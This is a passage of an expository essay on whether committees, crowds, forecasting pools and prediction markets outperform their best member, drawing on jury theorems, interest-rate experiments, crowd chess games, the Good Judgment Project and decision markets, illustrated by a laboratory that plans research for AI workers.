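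By that test, planning at the antibiotic laboratory is partly like work on an airliner and partly like playing Go. Different people can look for research lines, estimate their costs and check their toxicity, and others can verify much of that work. But deciding how many workers to move from soil bacteria to small proteins requires weighing everything together. The Go analogy therefore fits this final choice better than the whole job, and even the final choice improves with better information.

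Repeatable planning exercises, such as business simulations with several years of decisions, could test how far the analogy holds. Arbital's view would gain support if groups rarely met the best-member standard, if larger groups did no better than pairs, and if replacing only a company's chief executive sharply changed its results. If groups turned down plans that later proved best, that would support Miles's point about choosers.

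Evidence that groups of average planners regularly beat the best individual would count against the view, especially if their lead grew with each round of revision, because the single-round model can't produce a growing lead. A method that combined many people's partial strategies into one that none of them could improve would also count against it. A successful company is weak evidence either way, because it may owe its success to one exceptional person at the top. If a crowd lost to a chess champion after discussing each move for a few days, that would support the view for chess, but it would be weaker evidence about a laboratory that can spend a month testing its ideas.

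## Whether committees and crowds outperform their best member

### Condorcet's jury theorem

A group can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose 11 chemists vote on whether a molecule is toxic, and each of them is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 chemists it would be right 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785.

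According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one of the options is correct. It has two conditions:

- Every member has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- The members' mistakes are independent, so learning that one member is wrong tells you nothing about the others.

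For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is then

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. This probability rises with n and approaches 1 as the group grows.

The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes, so it applies to judging whether a molecule is toxic but not necessarily to choosing an aim.

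Members' errors are rarely independent in practice. A secret ballot stops members from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove shared errors, such as those caused by a misleading test result they have all read. Suppose the standard tests work well for 60% of molecules, and each chemist judges these correctly 90% of the time. For the other 40%, the tests mislead, and each chemist is right only 40% of the time, which makes a single chemist right 70% of the time overall. If all their errors were independent, a majority of 11 such chemists would be right 92% of the time. If they rely on the same tests and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right only about 70% of the time, no better than a single chemist.

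| Members | Right when tests work | Right when tests mislead | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 11 | Almost 100% | 25% | 69.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Three chemists do best here, and 11 do slightly worse than one. Going from one member to three gives most of the benefit on the easy molecules, while every further member makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard ones. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos make this argument for small committees in a 2018 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018). They point out that real committees rarely have more than 30 or 40 members, and that expert groups face mostly easy tasks and a few surprisingly hard ones.

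Larger groups remain better than smaller ones if misleading evidence is rare enough. A version of the theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as preferable to Condorcet's requires questions that members get right 60% of the time to be at least as common as questions they get right 40% of the time. The same applies to 70% and 30%, and so on. Even then, a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

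### One expert and four ordinary members

The theorem also assumes that all members are equally good, so there is no best member to beat. Suppose instead that a committee has one expert who is right 75% of the time and four members who are right 60% of the time. The majority is right if the expert and at least two of the others are right, or if the expert is wrong and at least three of the others are right:

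0.75 × 0.821 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.734

The committee therefore does slightly worse than the expert alone. It can do better by giving each member's vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. The expert's weight is 1.10 and the others' is 0.41, so the expert's vote counts for about 2.7 ordinary votes, and the committee overrules the expert only when all four others disagree. It is now right with probability

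0.75 × 0.974 + 0.25 × 0.130 = 0.763

If mistakes are independent and both options are equally likely beforehand, no other way of counting the votes does better.

The improvement over the expert is just over one percentage point, and the laboratory gets it only if it knows who the expert is. If it mistakenly gives the large weight to an ordinary member, the committee is right only 65.5% of the time. Weighting therefore beats a simple majority only if the laboratory has at least a 73% chance of identifying the real expert. Appointing the apparent expert as director beats a simple majority only if that chance is at least 90%.

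Past results do not reliably identify the expert. After each of the five members has made 20 decisions, the expert has the best record only about 63% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. A laboratory would be right 69% of the time if it used these records to choose a director and 72% if it used them to weight votes. A simple majority vote, which does not need the records, would be right 73% of the time. The philosopher David Estlund defends democracy on similar grounds. He grants that some citizens may be more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt.

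Whether a committee at an antibiotic laboratory outperforms its best member depends on the type of decision. The laboratory can test predictions about toxicity within days, so its managers soon learn whose votes deserve more weight. It may take years to learn whether backing soil bacteria over small proteins was right, and few directors make 20 such decisions in a career.

### Committees that set interest rates

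Alan Blinder's time as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, gave him the impression that committees are slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000) by having Princeton students play two games, each with 20 groups of five. The students played some rounds alone and others as a group, so the researchers could compare each group with its own members.

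In one game, a computer drew balls from an urn that started with equal numbers of red and blue. At some point in the first ten draws, one colour's share rose to 70%, and players had to guess which colour. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for every draw they waited after the change. In the other game, players set interest rates for a simulated economy over 20 quarters. They had to notice a hidden shock to unemployment and keep both unemployment and inflation near their targets.

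In the urn game, groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7. Groups picked the wrong colour in 10.7% of rounds, compared with 15.7% for individuals. No strategy could average more than 89.25 points, so groups closed more than half of the gap between individuals and perfect play. In the interest-rate game, groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3, a modest gain of about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual scores. Groups also made their first rate change in the wrong direction less often (9.5% against 15.7%).

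Groups didn't need more information than individuals before they decided. They waited 6.6 draws in the urn game, against 6.4 for individuals, and 2.3 quarters in the interest-rate game, against 2.45. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, Blinder and Morgan counted draws and quarters, not minutes, and were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. Their finding suggests that a committee that waits for monthly test results can act on the same month's data as a director would. It is little help in judging a committee that must answer questions from AI workers all day.

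Requiring a group to be unanimous also made no difference. Once three or four members agreed, the others nearly always joined them immediately. This kept the groups quick, but it also meant that a unanimity rule gave almost no protection against a mistaken majority.

These results compare groups with their average member. In the urn game, four of the 100 players had scores that differed significantly from the others in their group, about as many as chance would produce, so comparing groups with their best member would make little sense. In the interest-rate game, there were 15 such players. Even so, the best player's score did little to explain how well a group played, so the groups were not simply following their strongest member.

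In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), the Bank of England economists Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot ran a larger version of the interest-rate game and did make the comparison. They recruited 170 students at the London School of Economics and put them in 34 committees of five. Each student played four rounds alone, then eight in a committee, then four more alone. In the committee rounds, a computer applied the median of the five votes. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41, while a rule based on knowledge of how the game's economy worked scored 85.

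Some students misunderstood how the economy worked and scored far below zero. They dragged down the individual average but had little effect on a median vote, which explains part of this large gain. But the committees also scored about 13 points more than their median member did when playing alone in the last four rounds. The committees moved interest rates much less than individuals did. In the individual rounds, 92% of players changed rates more aggressively than the benchmark rule, but only 9% of committees did.

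The best player in each committee averaged 65, only 3 points below the committees, a difference that was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The best player's average includes four rounds played before anyone had experience with the game, which biases the comparison toward the committees. There is also a bias toward the individuals, because the best of five people picked after the fact is likely to have been lucky. When the economists ranked the players by the last four rounds only, committees did no better than their best member, though they still clearly beat the second best.

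A tie is a good result for the committees because, as the economists point out, no one had to know in advance who the best player was.

Discussion did not help the committees. Those that could talk averaged 67, and those that could only see one another's votes averaged 69, an insignificant difference. A laboratory could therefore save time by having members vote without meeting, at least when everyone sees the same data and can watch the results.

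In *Leadership in Groups*, a follow-up with the same kind of game, Blinder and Morgan found that groups of eight beat groups of four by a very small margin. Groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. The players were 200 students, according to Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*. They had just met, though, and a leader who has spent years choosing the committee and learning its members' strengths might add more.

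### Puzzles on which groups beat their best member

Groups outperform the best individual most clearly on logic puzzles. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, gave people a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, then guessed part of the code and learned whether they were right. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and they used more complex equations, which revealed more of the code.

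Groups of three beat the best individuals, even though choosing the best individuals after seeing the results favours them in the comparison. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, according to Scientific American, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on similar puzzles, in which letters replace the digits of a sum.

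Groups did less well when they had to work out a hidden rule from examples. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four matched only the second-best of four individuals at finding the correct rule, but they matched the best individual at avoiding implausible rules. This fits the earlier evidence that other people are most useful for catching mistakes.

The difference is probably due to how easily one member can prove a point to the others. In a letter code, whoever finds the right equation can show that it works. When the task is to find a hidden rule, several rules may fit the same examples, so the member with the right one may fail to convince the rest. Long-range planning is more like the hidden-rule task, because plans are hard to check in advance.

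### What only one member knows

In the interest-rate games, every member saw the same figures. Real committees bring people together because they know different things, and discussion should help most when they do. Suppose three members of the laboratory's committee must choose between altering an old antibiotic and designing a small protein. All three know the same three facts in favour of the old antibiotic. Six equally important facts favour the protein, but each member knows only a different two of them. Each member therefore prefers the old antibiotic, by three facts to two. Together, they know enough to see that the protein is the better choice, by six facts to three.

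Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. A vote, weighted or not, can't solve it because all three members would choose the wrong option. No member could solve it alone as director either. *Process gains in group decision making* emphasises that the group has the potential to beat every individual. It can do so only if its members tell one another what they know.

Committees and crowds often don't outperform their best member. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups discussed candidates for a student office after each member had read a different selection of facts. Discussion mostly strengthened the preferences that members already had. People tend to talk about what everyone knows, partly because more of them can bring it up. If three members each know five facts and mention one at random, a fact they all know has a 49% chance of coming up, against 20% for a fact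 only one of them knows.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the facts. *Quality of group decisions by board members* draws on their work to argue that company boards have the same weakness, because groups tend to stick with whatever most members favoured before the meeting.

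The size of this effect depends on the design of the studies, since researchers choose the facts so that members initially prefer the wrong option. In ordinary decisions, the facts that everyone knows often favor the right option, and a group that ignores the rest loses little. But the effect should concern a laboratory that divides its AI workers among specialists, because a toxicologist may be the only person who has read the workers' reports on liver damage. If every member circulated a list of findings before anyone stated a preference, the group could judge the options on all the evidence.

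Discussion can also make a schedule worse. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) compared the completion times people predicted alone with those they agreed on as a group. People were already too optimistic alone, and discussion made them more so because it focused them on reasons the work would go well. A planner sequencing subgoals depends on such estimates, so it would be safer to collect them in writing before the committee meets and compare them with how long similar work took.

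### Crowds against chess champions

All of these tasks take minutes or hours. Chess is a better test of long plans because a move's benefit can take 20 moves to appear, and several world champions have played single games against large crowds online.

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The crowd played whichever move got the most votes. A move took about two days, including 12 hours for four young analysts to write recommendations and 18 hours for discussion and voting. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

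The crowd played so well largely because of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst who was already the American women's champion. On move 10 she found a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and persuaded another analyst to recommend it too. She then kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it with every suggestion and refutation from the discussion board. The tree prevented people from repeating one another's work and showed voters why a move was good. Stronger players began sending her their ideas, and her recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50.

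The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) blames the crowd's defeat on the voting system, because voters ignored the best advice at a key moment. Krush's supporters blamed move 58, when her recommendation arrived late and a weaker move won by 49% to 44%. But computer analysis after the game showed that her move would have lost too. The position was a draw until move 54, when the crowd lost by trusting Krush, its most influential member, and giving up a pawn on her advice. She had usually deserved that trust until then. Another analyst, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a queen move that would have kept the draw.

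More recent crowds have done somewhat better. Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* reports that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 29 days in 2024. But in 2025, a crowd of 143,000, with five coaches advising it, held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in 32 moves over 46 days. They played a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns are shuffled, so neither side could rely on memorised openings.

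The crowd nearly lost that game on move five. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and the chosen move got only 700 more votes. Carlsen thought he had a small advantage early on, but that the crowd later gave him no chances. One coach, Dane Mattson, said the players became more organised after a discouraging stretch around move 12. They began to look for moves that would lose immediately and asked how Carlsen could win if they didn't collapse. The 508,000 votes come to about 16,000 per move, so most of the 143,000 players did not vote on most moves.

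Crowds also lost to Anatoly Karpov in 1996 and to Carlsen in 2014, when he played his home country. Their only other draw in these games was in 2002, against an 11-year-old Carlsen. They have therefore drawn one of five games against adult champions, which seems to support the view that strategic skill doesn't add up across people.

However, these games don't show whether the crowd outperformed its own strongest player, because they only matched it against an opposing champion. Nobody knows how Krush or one of the 2025 coaches would have done alone with two days per move. The crowds were certainly much better than their average member, who would have lost to Kasparov quickly. The contrast between Karpov's easy win in 1996 and Kasparov's hard one in 1999 suggests that organised analysis helps, but two games with different opponents and different crowds can't prove it.

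Chess programs make the results even harder to interpret. Krush and the other analysts used them in 1999, though the programs of the time gave worthless advice in the endgame. Today a program on a phone plays better than Carlsen. A few thousand of the 143,000 participants may have copied a program's move at home, which nobody can check, so the draw might reflect the program's skill more than the crowd's. The coaches are a simpler explanation, since anyone who followed a strong player's advice voted without judging the move themselves.

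The 1999 crowd was also at a disadvantage because Kasparov read its discussion board during the game, as he admitted afterwards. A laboratory would have the same disadvantage if it planned in public, because its competitors could read its plans.

A fair test would have a crowd and its best member each play dozens of chess games against the same opponent, under supervision and without chess programs. Even that would leave out much of what makes planning hard, because in chess both sides see the whole board, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on what winning means.

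### Majorities that contradict one another

When a crowd votes on one move at a time, its moves may not belong to the same plan. On move 26 of Kasparov's game, a sharp attacking move beat a cautious one by 42.61% to 42.14%, and a slightly different turnout could have produced an attack on one day and a retreat on the next. Krush's tree reduced this risk by giving voters a whole line of play to support. Committees have the same problem when they make a series of linked decisions, and they can contradict themselves even if every member is consistent.

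Suppose three members of the laboratory's committee must decide whether to fund a trial of a new drug. They all agree that they should fund it if and only if the drug is safe and effective.

| | Safe? | Effective? | Fund the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority holds that the drug is safe, a majority holds that it is effective, and a majority refuses to fund the trial. A director who gave those three answers would seem confused, but Ana, Ben and Carla are each consistent. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

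Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No voting method can accept any consistent set of opinions from its members, count everyone equally, treat every question by the same rule, and always produce complete and consistent answers. A committee has to give up at least one of these, and each remedy has a price:

- Vote only on safety and effectiveness, and let the funding decision follow. The committee funds the trial although two of its three members oppose it. Ben also has a reason to lie, because he can block the trial by voting that the drug is unsafe.
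- Vote only on funding. The committee refuses, but has no agreed reason to give, so its AI workers don't know whether to look for a safer drug or a more effective one.
- Accept an answer only if more than two thirds of the members support it. This prevents the contradiction, but here the committee would decide nothing at all.
- Let one member answer all three questions. The answers are consistent, but the committee loses the benefit of pooling judgments.
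- Talk until the members' views are similar enough for the conflict to disappear. This takes time, and members may agree because they have adopted the same mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares voting on the premises (safety and effectiveness) with voting on the conclusion. The better method depends roughly on whether members are good at judging the premises or the conclusion. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time about safety and about effectiveness, makes independent mistakes, and votes for funding only after judging the drug both safe and effective. If the drug is in fact both, the committee correctly funds the trial 80% of the time when it votes on the premises, but only 70% of the time when it votes directly on funding. The 10-point difference comes from cases in which a majority accepts each premise but a majority also votes against funding.

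Voting directly on funding is slightly better at stopping bad trials. If the drug is safe but doesn't work, the committee correctly refuses funding 93% of the time, compared with 91% when it votes on the premises. A laboratory that can afford a few wasted trials but especially wants to avoid missing a good drug should therefore vote on the premises. One that can pay for only one trial might prefer to vote directly on funding.

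A single member this reliable would support funding a good drug only 64% of the time, so the committee beats its members under either rule. But a real plan contains dozens of linked judgments, and a committee often votes on them months apart. It may find the drug safe in January and effective in April, so its AI workers spend the spring designing a trial that it refuses to fund in June.

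## Whether pooled forecasts and prediction markets can choose plans

A vote records little about how confident people are. If one chemist thinks a molecule is 51% likely to be toxic and another thinks 99%, they cast the same vote. A forecasting pool keeps that information, and so does a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. Both only predict results, but the economist Robin Hanson has proposed using prediction markets to choose between options as well.

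### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Suppose n chemists each estimate how many months a research line will take. Each estimate has an average squared error of s², and the errors of any two chemists have a correlation of ρ. The squared error of the group's mean estimate is then, on average,

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Multiplying out the square gives n terms for single chemists, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of chemists, each equal to ρs². Dividing their sum by n² gives the formula.

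The term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as the group grows, but ρ stays the same because it is the shared error. If s² is 1 and ρ is 0.3, the squared error is 0.37 for 10 people and 0.307 for 100, and it never falls below 0.3. Averaging ten people gives 90% of the improvement that averaging can bring. A single chemist with a squared error of 0.25 would be more accurate than such a crowd of any size.

Finding forecasters who make different mistakes helps more than finding more forecasters. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the error variance of their average forecast is 0.28 times that of a single forecaster. With a correlation of 0.3, even a million forecasters can't reduce it below 0.3 times.

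Giving more weight to people with a good track record can also help. Suppose one chemist has a squared error of 1 and another has 4, and their errors are independent. The plain average of their estimates has a squared error of 1.25, which is worse than the better chemist's alone. With 80% of the weight on the better chemist, the error falls to 0.8, which is lower than either chemist's alone. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker chemist is zero.

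Short track records make it hard to set the weights. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites an older finding that simple averages often do as well as more elaborate methods.

### Moving the average away from one half

An average of probabilities is often too cautious. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two people each see the coin land heads once, and each correctly concludes that the next flip has a 2/3 chance of heads. The average of their forecasts is also 2/3, which is right if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the right forecast is 3/4.

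*Extremizing* corrects for this by pushing the average p away from one half:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

When a is 1, the average stays the same. When a is 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78% and an average of 90% becomes 96%. An a of about 1.6 raises an average of 2/3 to 3/4.

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) gives another reason for extremizing. People who know little about a question sensibly answer close to 50%. If half the crowd has good evidence and says 90% while the other half knows nothing and says 50%, the average is 70%, although the evidence supports 90%. Averaging the forecasts first and then extremizing the result produced the lowest errors. Extremizing each forecast before averaging worked less well, partly because a forecast of 0% or 100% becomes infinite in the calculation.

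Extremizing can also make forecasts worse. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that extremizing adds to the error when forecasters share a biased starting point. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one method of averaging, that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm when people have different information, but does not guarantee that this will help on any single question. If the laboratory's chemists have all read the same summary by the AI workers, they are like two people who saw the same coin flip, and the laboratory should not extremize their average.

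### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of these methods began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between five university teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its forecasters answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time during that period.

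The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions online in teams of up to 25. Within each group, a random third received no training, another third practised imagining different scenarios, and the rest had about 45 minutes of training in probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar events. In the second year, the project also put the 60 best forecasters, the top 2%, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

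All three measures seemed to work. These are the average scores of individual forecasters in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
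| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training helped a little, working in teams helped more, and the superforecasters forecast far better than everyone else. The teams' success differs from the results on hidden profiles, where discussion often failed to bring out what only one member knew. These teams wrote to one another online over weeks, had training in sharing evidence and criticising forecasts, and did not need to agree on an answer.

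The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because the project chose them for their results instead of assigning them at random. They were skilled, worked with other skilled people, and made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for regular teams. We can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed to their lead.

The effects of training and teams are also in dispute. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a 2024 reanalysis, Hauenstein and colleagues point out that forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, so someone could look skilled by picking easy questions and answering late. Once they controlled for these choices, the effects of teams and training on underlying ability mostly shrank or disappeared, and some reversed. Mellers replied in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*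 that choosing questions and timing well is part of a forecaster's skill. She proposed a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

Hauenstein and colleagues raise the more relevant concern for planning. A steering committee can't skip the question of whether soil bacteria will yield a drug, and it needs the answer before it commits its workers. The first-week scores are therefore the best guide to what a planner could expect.

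### Pools against the best individuals

The Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. It also repeats a well-known claim that the project beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes part of that gap to how the forecasts were combined, since the analysts traded in a prediction market while the project used its own best algorithm. The gap is therefore weak evidence that amateurs know more than analysts.

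None of this shows that a pool beats its best member. A separate contest with 508 entrants, from a report that the blog Isegoria quotes, comes closer to showing it. The simple average of all entrants' forecasts scored better than 84% of entrants, about the same as the median superforecaster who took part. An adjusted average beat 85%, and the average of the 12 superforecasters' forecasts beat 97%.

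About 80 people beat the average of the whole crowd, and about 15 beat the average of the superforecasters. Some of them were surely lucky, and a laboratory that wanted to rely on them would have had to identify them before the contest. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that differences in accuracy among 743 of the project's forecasters were consistent over time, so past accuracy helps predict future accuracy.

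But past records are not reliable enough for a laboratory to pick one person. Among ordinary forecasters in later years of the project, ranks in one season had a correlation of only 0.38 with ranks in the next. Someone two standard deviations above the average one year would, on average, be about 0.8 standard deviations above it the next. Averaging the forecasts of a dozen people with good records is safer than relying on the top-ranked forecaster.

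### Markets and polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs $30, traders who think the event is more than 30% likely have a reason to buy, and their buying pushes the price up. The market therefore gives more weight to people confident enough to bet, and no organiser has to choose the weights.

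The Good Judgment Project also compared markets with forecasting pools, which its researchers call *prediction polls*. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, which covers more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, reports that market prices were more accurate than the simple average of a poll's forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good track records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

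That market needed a buyer and a seller to agree on each trade, which works badly when few people trade. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested Hanson's alternative, in which a computer program always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. About 700 traders were randomly assigned to each kind of market. On 147 questions, Hanson's design scored 0.211 and the ordinary market scored 0.245. The gap was widest early on and on questions with few traders, as Hanson had predicted.

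They then ran Hanson's design against team polls on 136 questions, with both ordinary and elite forecasters:

| | Ordinary crowd (over 400 people) | Elite crowd (under 140 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, weighted and extremized | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Accuracy depended far more on who took part than on whether they used polls or markets. The elite crowds beat the ordinary ones by about 0.045, while polls and markets differed by about 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Even a plain average of forecasts from two elite teams (24 to 28 people) was more accurate than the best algorithm applied to 430 ordinary forecasters, even though that algorithm gave the most accurate ordinary forecaster 16 times the weight of the median one.

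Market prices can also be too close to 50%. Extremizing the elite market's prices with an a of 1.32 improved its score from 0.173 to 0.161. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that adding people's stated beliefs to market prices made the forecasts more accurate, so the prices did not reflect everything people knew. A laboratory that runs a market could also ask its traders for their probabilities.

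### Markets inside companies

A laboratory would have far fewer traders than a public market, and some would work on the research lines they were betting on. Companies have had the same problem with internal markets on sales, launch dates and demand for new product features. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a company they call Firm X, which their 2013 working paper identifies as Koch Industries. At all three companies, the markets improved on experts' forecasts, with squared error up to 25% lower. This comparison is close to the best-member standard, because the companies would otherwise have relied on those experts.

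The traders still shared some mistakes. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google's markets were too optimistic, especially on days when the company's share price rose. New employees were more optimistic than others, and people who sat within a few feet of one another made similar trades. Sitting together therefore raises ρ in the formula for the average. Traders in a laboratory's market might likewise overrate every research line in the week after a success.

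Despite their accuracy, internal prediction markets have not become a normal way to run a company. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record at Google and many other firms. Confidentiality is one obstacle, because a price that every employee can see may reveal a secret. According to Atanasov and colleagues, Google's chief economist Hal Varian said concerns about data were a key reason Google closed one of its markets. Using a small group of elite forecasters instead would leak less information.

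### How accuracy falls with distance

The median question in the Good Judgment Project lasted 82 days, while a research line in the antibiotic laboratory may take years. In the project's second year, even the superforecasters' average score was more than three times as bad in the first week of a question as in the last. Atanasov and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of two markets and found that the error rose by about 0.2 for every additional 100 days remaining until the outcome was known.

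On that line, the ordinary market's forecasts a little over five months ahead would be no better than always saying 50%. The line can't be right that far out, since a forecaster can always use how often similar events happen. But it shows how quickly accuracy falls within the range the project tested, so a pool's good record at three months doesn't show that it will be useful at three years.

Barak and Edelman also expect a skilled forecaster's lead to shrink as forecasts look further ahead. Over three months, the project's scores show this only if the lead is measured as a proportion, which was smaller in the first week than in the last. In points, superforecasters' lead over untrained people working alone was slightly larger in the first week (0.21) than in the last (0.19). The result may be different for forecasts over several years.

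A planner can avoid some of the difficulty by splitting a distant question into nearer ones, such as whether a molecule will pass its toxicity tests by March. But small errors in the same direction compound when the forecasts are multiplied together. If a drug has to pass five stages, and has a 60% chance of passing each one given that it passed the earlier ones, its chance of passing all five is 8%. If the pooled forecast for each stage is 65%, the combined forecast is 12%, about one and a half times the true chance.

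A question can also be worded so that its answer has little to do with what the planner cares about. In September 2011, the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such events, and lowered their estimates over time. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with broken glass, so the answer was yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, even worse than untrained people working alone. Their forecast may have been reasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But a government worried about a naval war would have learned little from either the forecast or the outcome.

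### From a forecast to a plan

Suppose a pooled forecast gives soil bacteria a 45% chance of yielding a usable drug candidate within three years, and a modified version of an old antibiotic a 35% chance. These estimates help a director choose between the two, but they don't help if the best option isn't on the list. They also assume that the goal is one usable candidate within three years, while another committee might prefer a riskier line of research that could produce a whole family of drugs.

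Sequencing is another problem because the number of possible plans grows quickly. Five tasks can be done in 120 different orders, and the laboratory can divide its 300 workers, in blocks of ten, among four research lines in 5,456 ways. Forecasters could not consider every plan seriously, so someone has to choose a handful to ask about, and that choice is already a large part of planning.

A *decision market* links forecasts to a choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes its two parts, a separate prediction market for each option and a rule that turns the prices into a decision. Hanson described the idea in 1999 and later used the term *futarchy* for a government or other organisation ruling itself this way. Under futarchy, people would vote on the goal and how to measure success, and market prices would determine the policies.

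The laboratory could use one to choose between soil bacteria and small proteins:

1. The committee defines success as a usable drug candidate within three years.
2. It opens one market on whether soil bacteria will succeed if chosen, and another on whether proteins will.
3. People trade for a month.
4. The laboratory pursues the line with the higher price.
5. It cancels all bets on the other line and returns the money.
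6. After three years, contracts on the chosen line pay $100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

With few traders, the laboratory would probably use Hanson's market scoring rule. The price of a contract on success is

$100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y is the number of contracts sold on success and n the number sold on failure. The organiser picks b, and a larger b makes the price move less with each trade. The project used a b of 250.

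Suppose the soil bacteria market opens at $50 and a microbiologist who believes the chance of success is 70% buys 100 contracts. The price rises to $59.87, and she pays about $5,500. If the laboratory chooses soil bacteria and they succeed, she receives $10,000 and makes about $4,500. If they fail, she loses the $5,500. If the laboratory chooses proteins, she gets her money back. She still expects to gain by buying more, so if she can afford it, she will keep buying until the price reaches $70, which matches her estimate.

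This is why Hanson calls it a scoring rule. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that each trader receives the score of the new price minus the score of the old one, so trading amounts to making forecasts one after another. The laboratory pays for the information, but it can lose at most about $17,300 in this market, however many people trade.

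### Why a price may not show what a choice would cause

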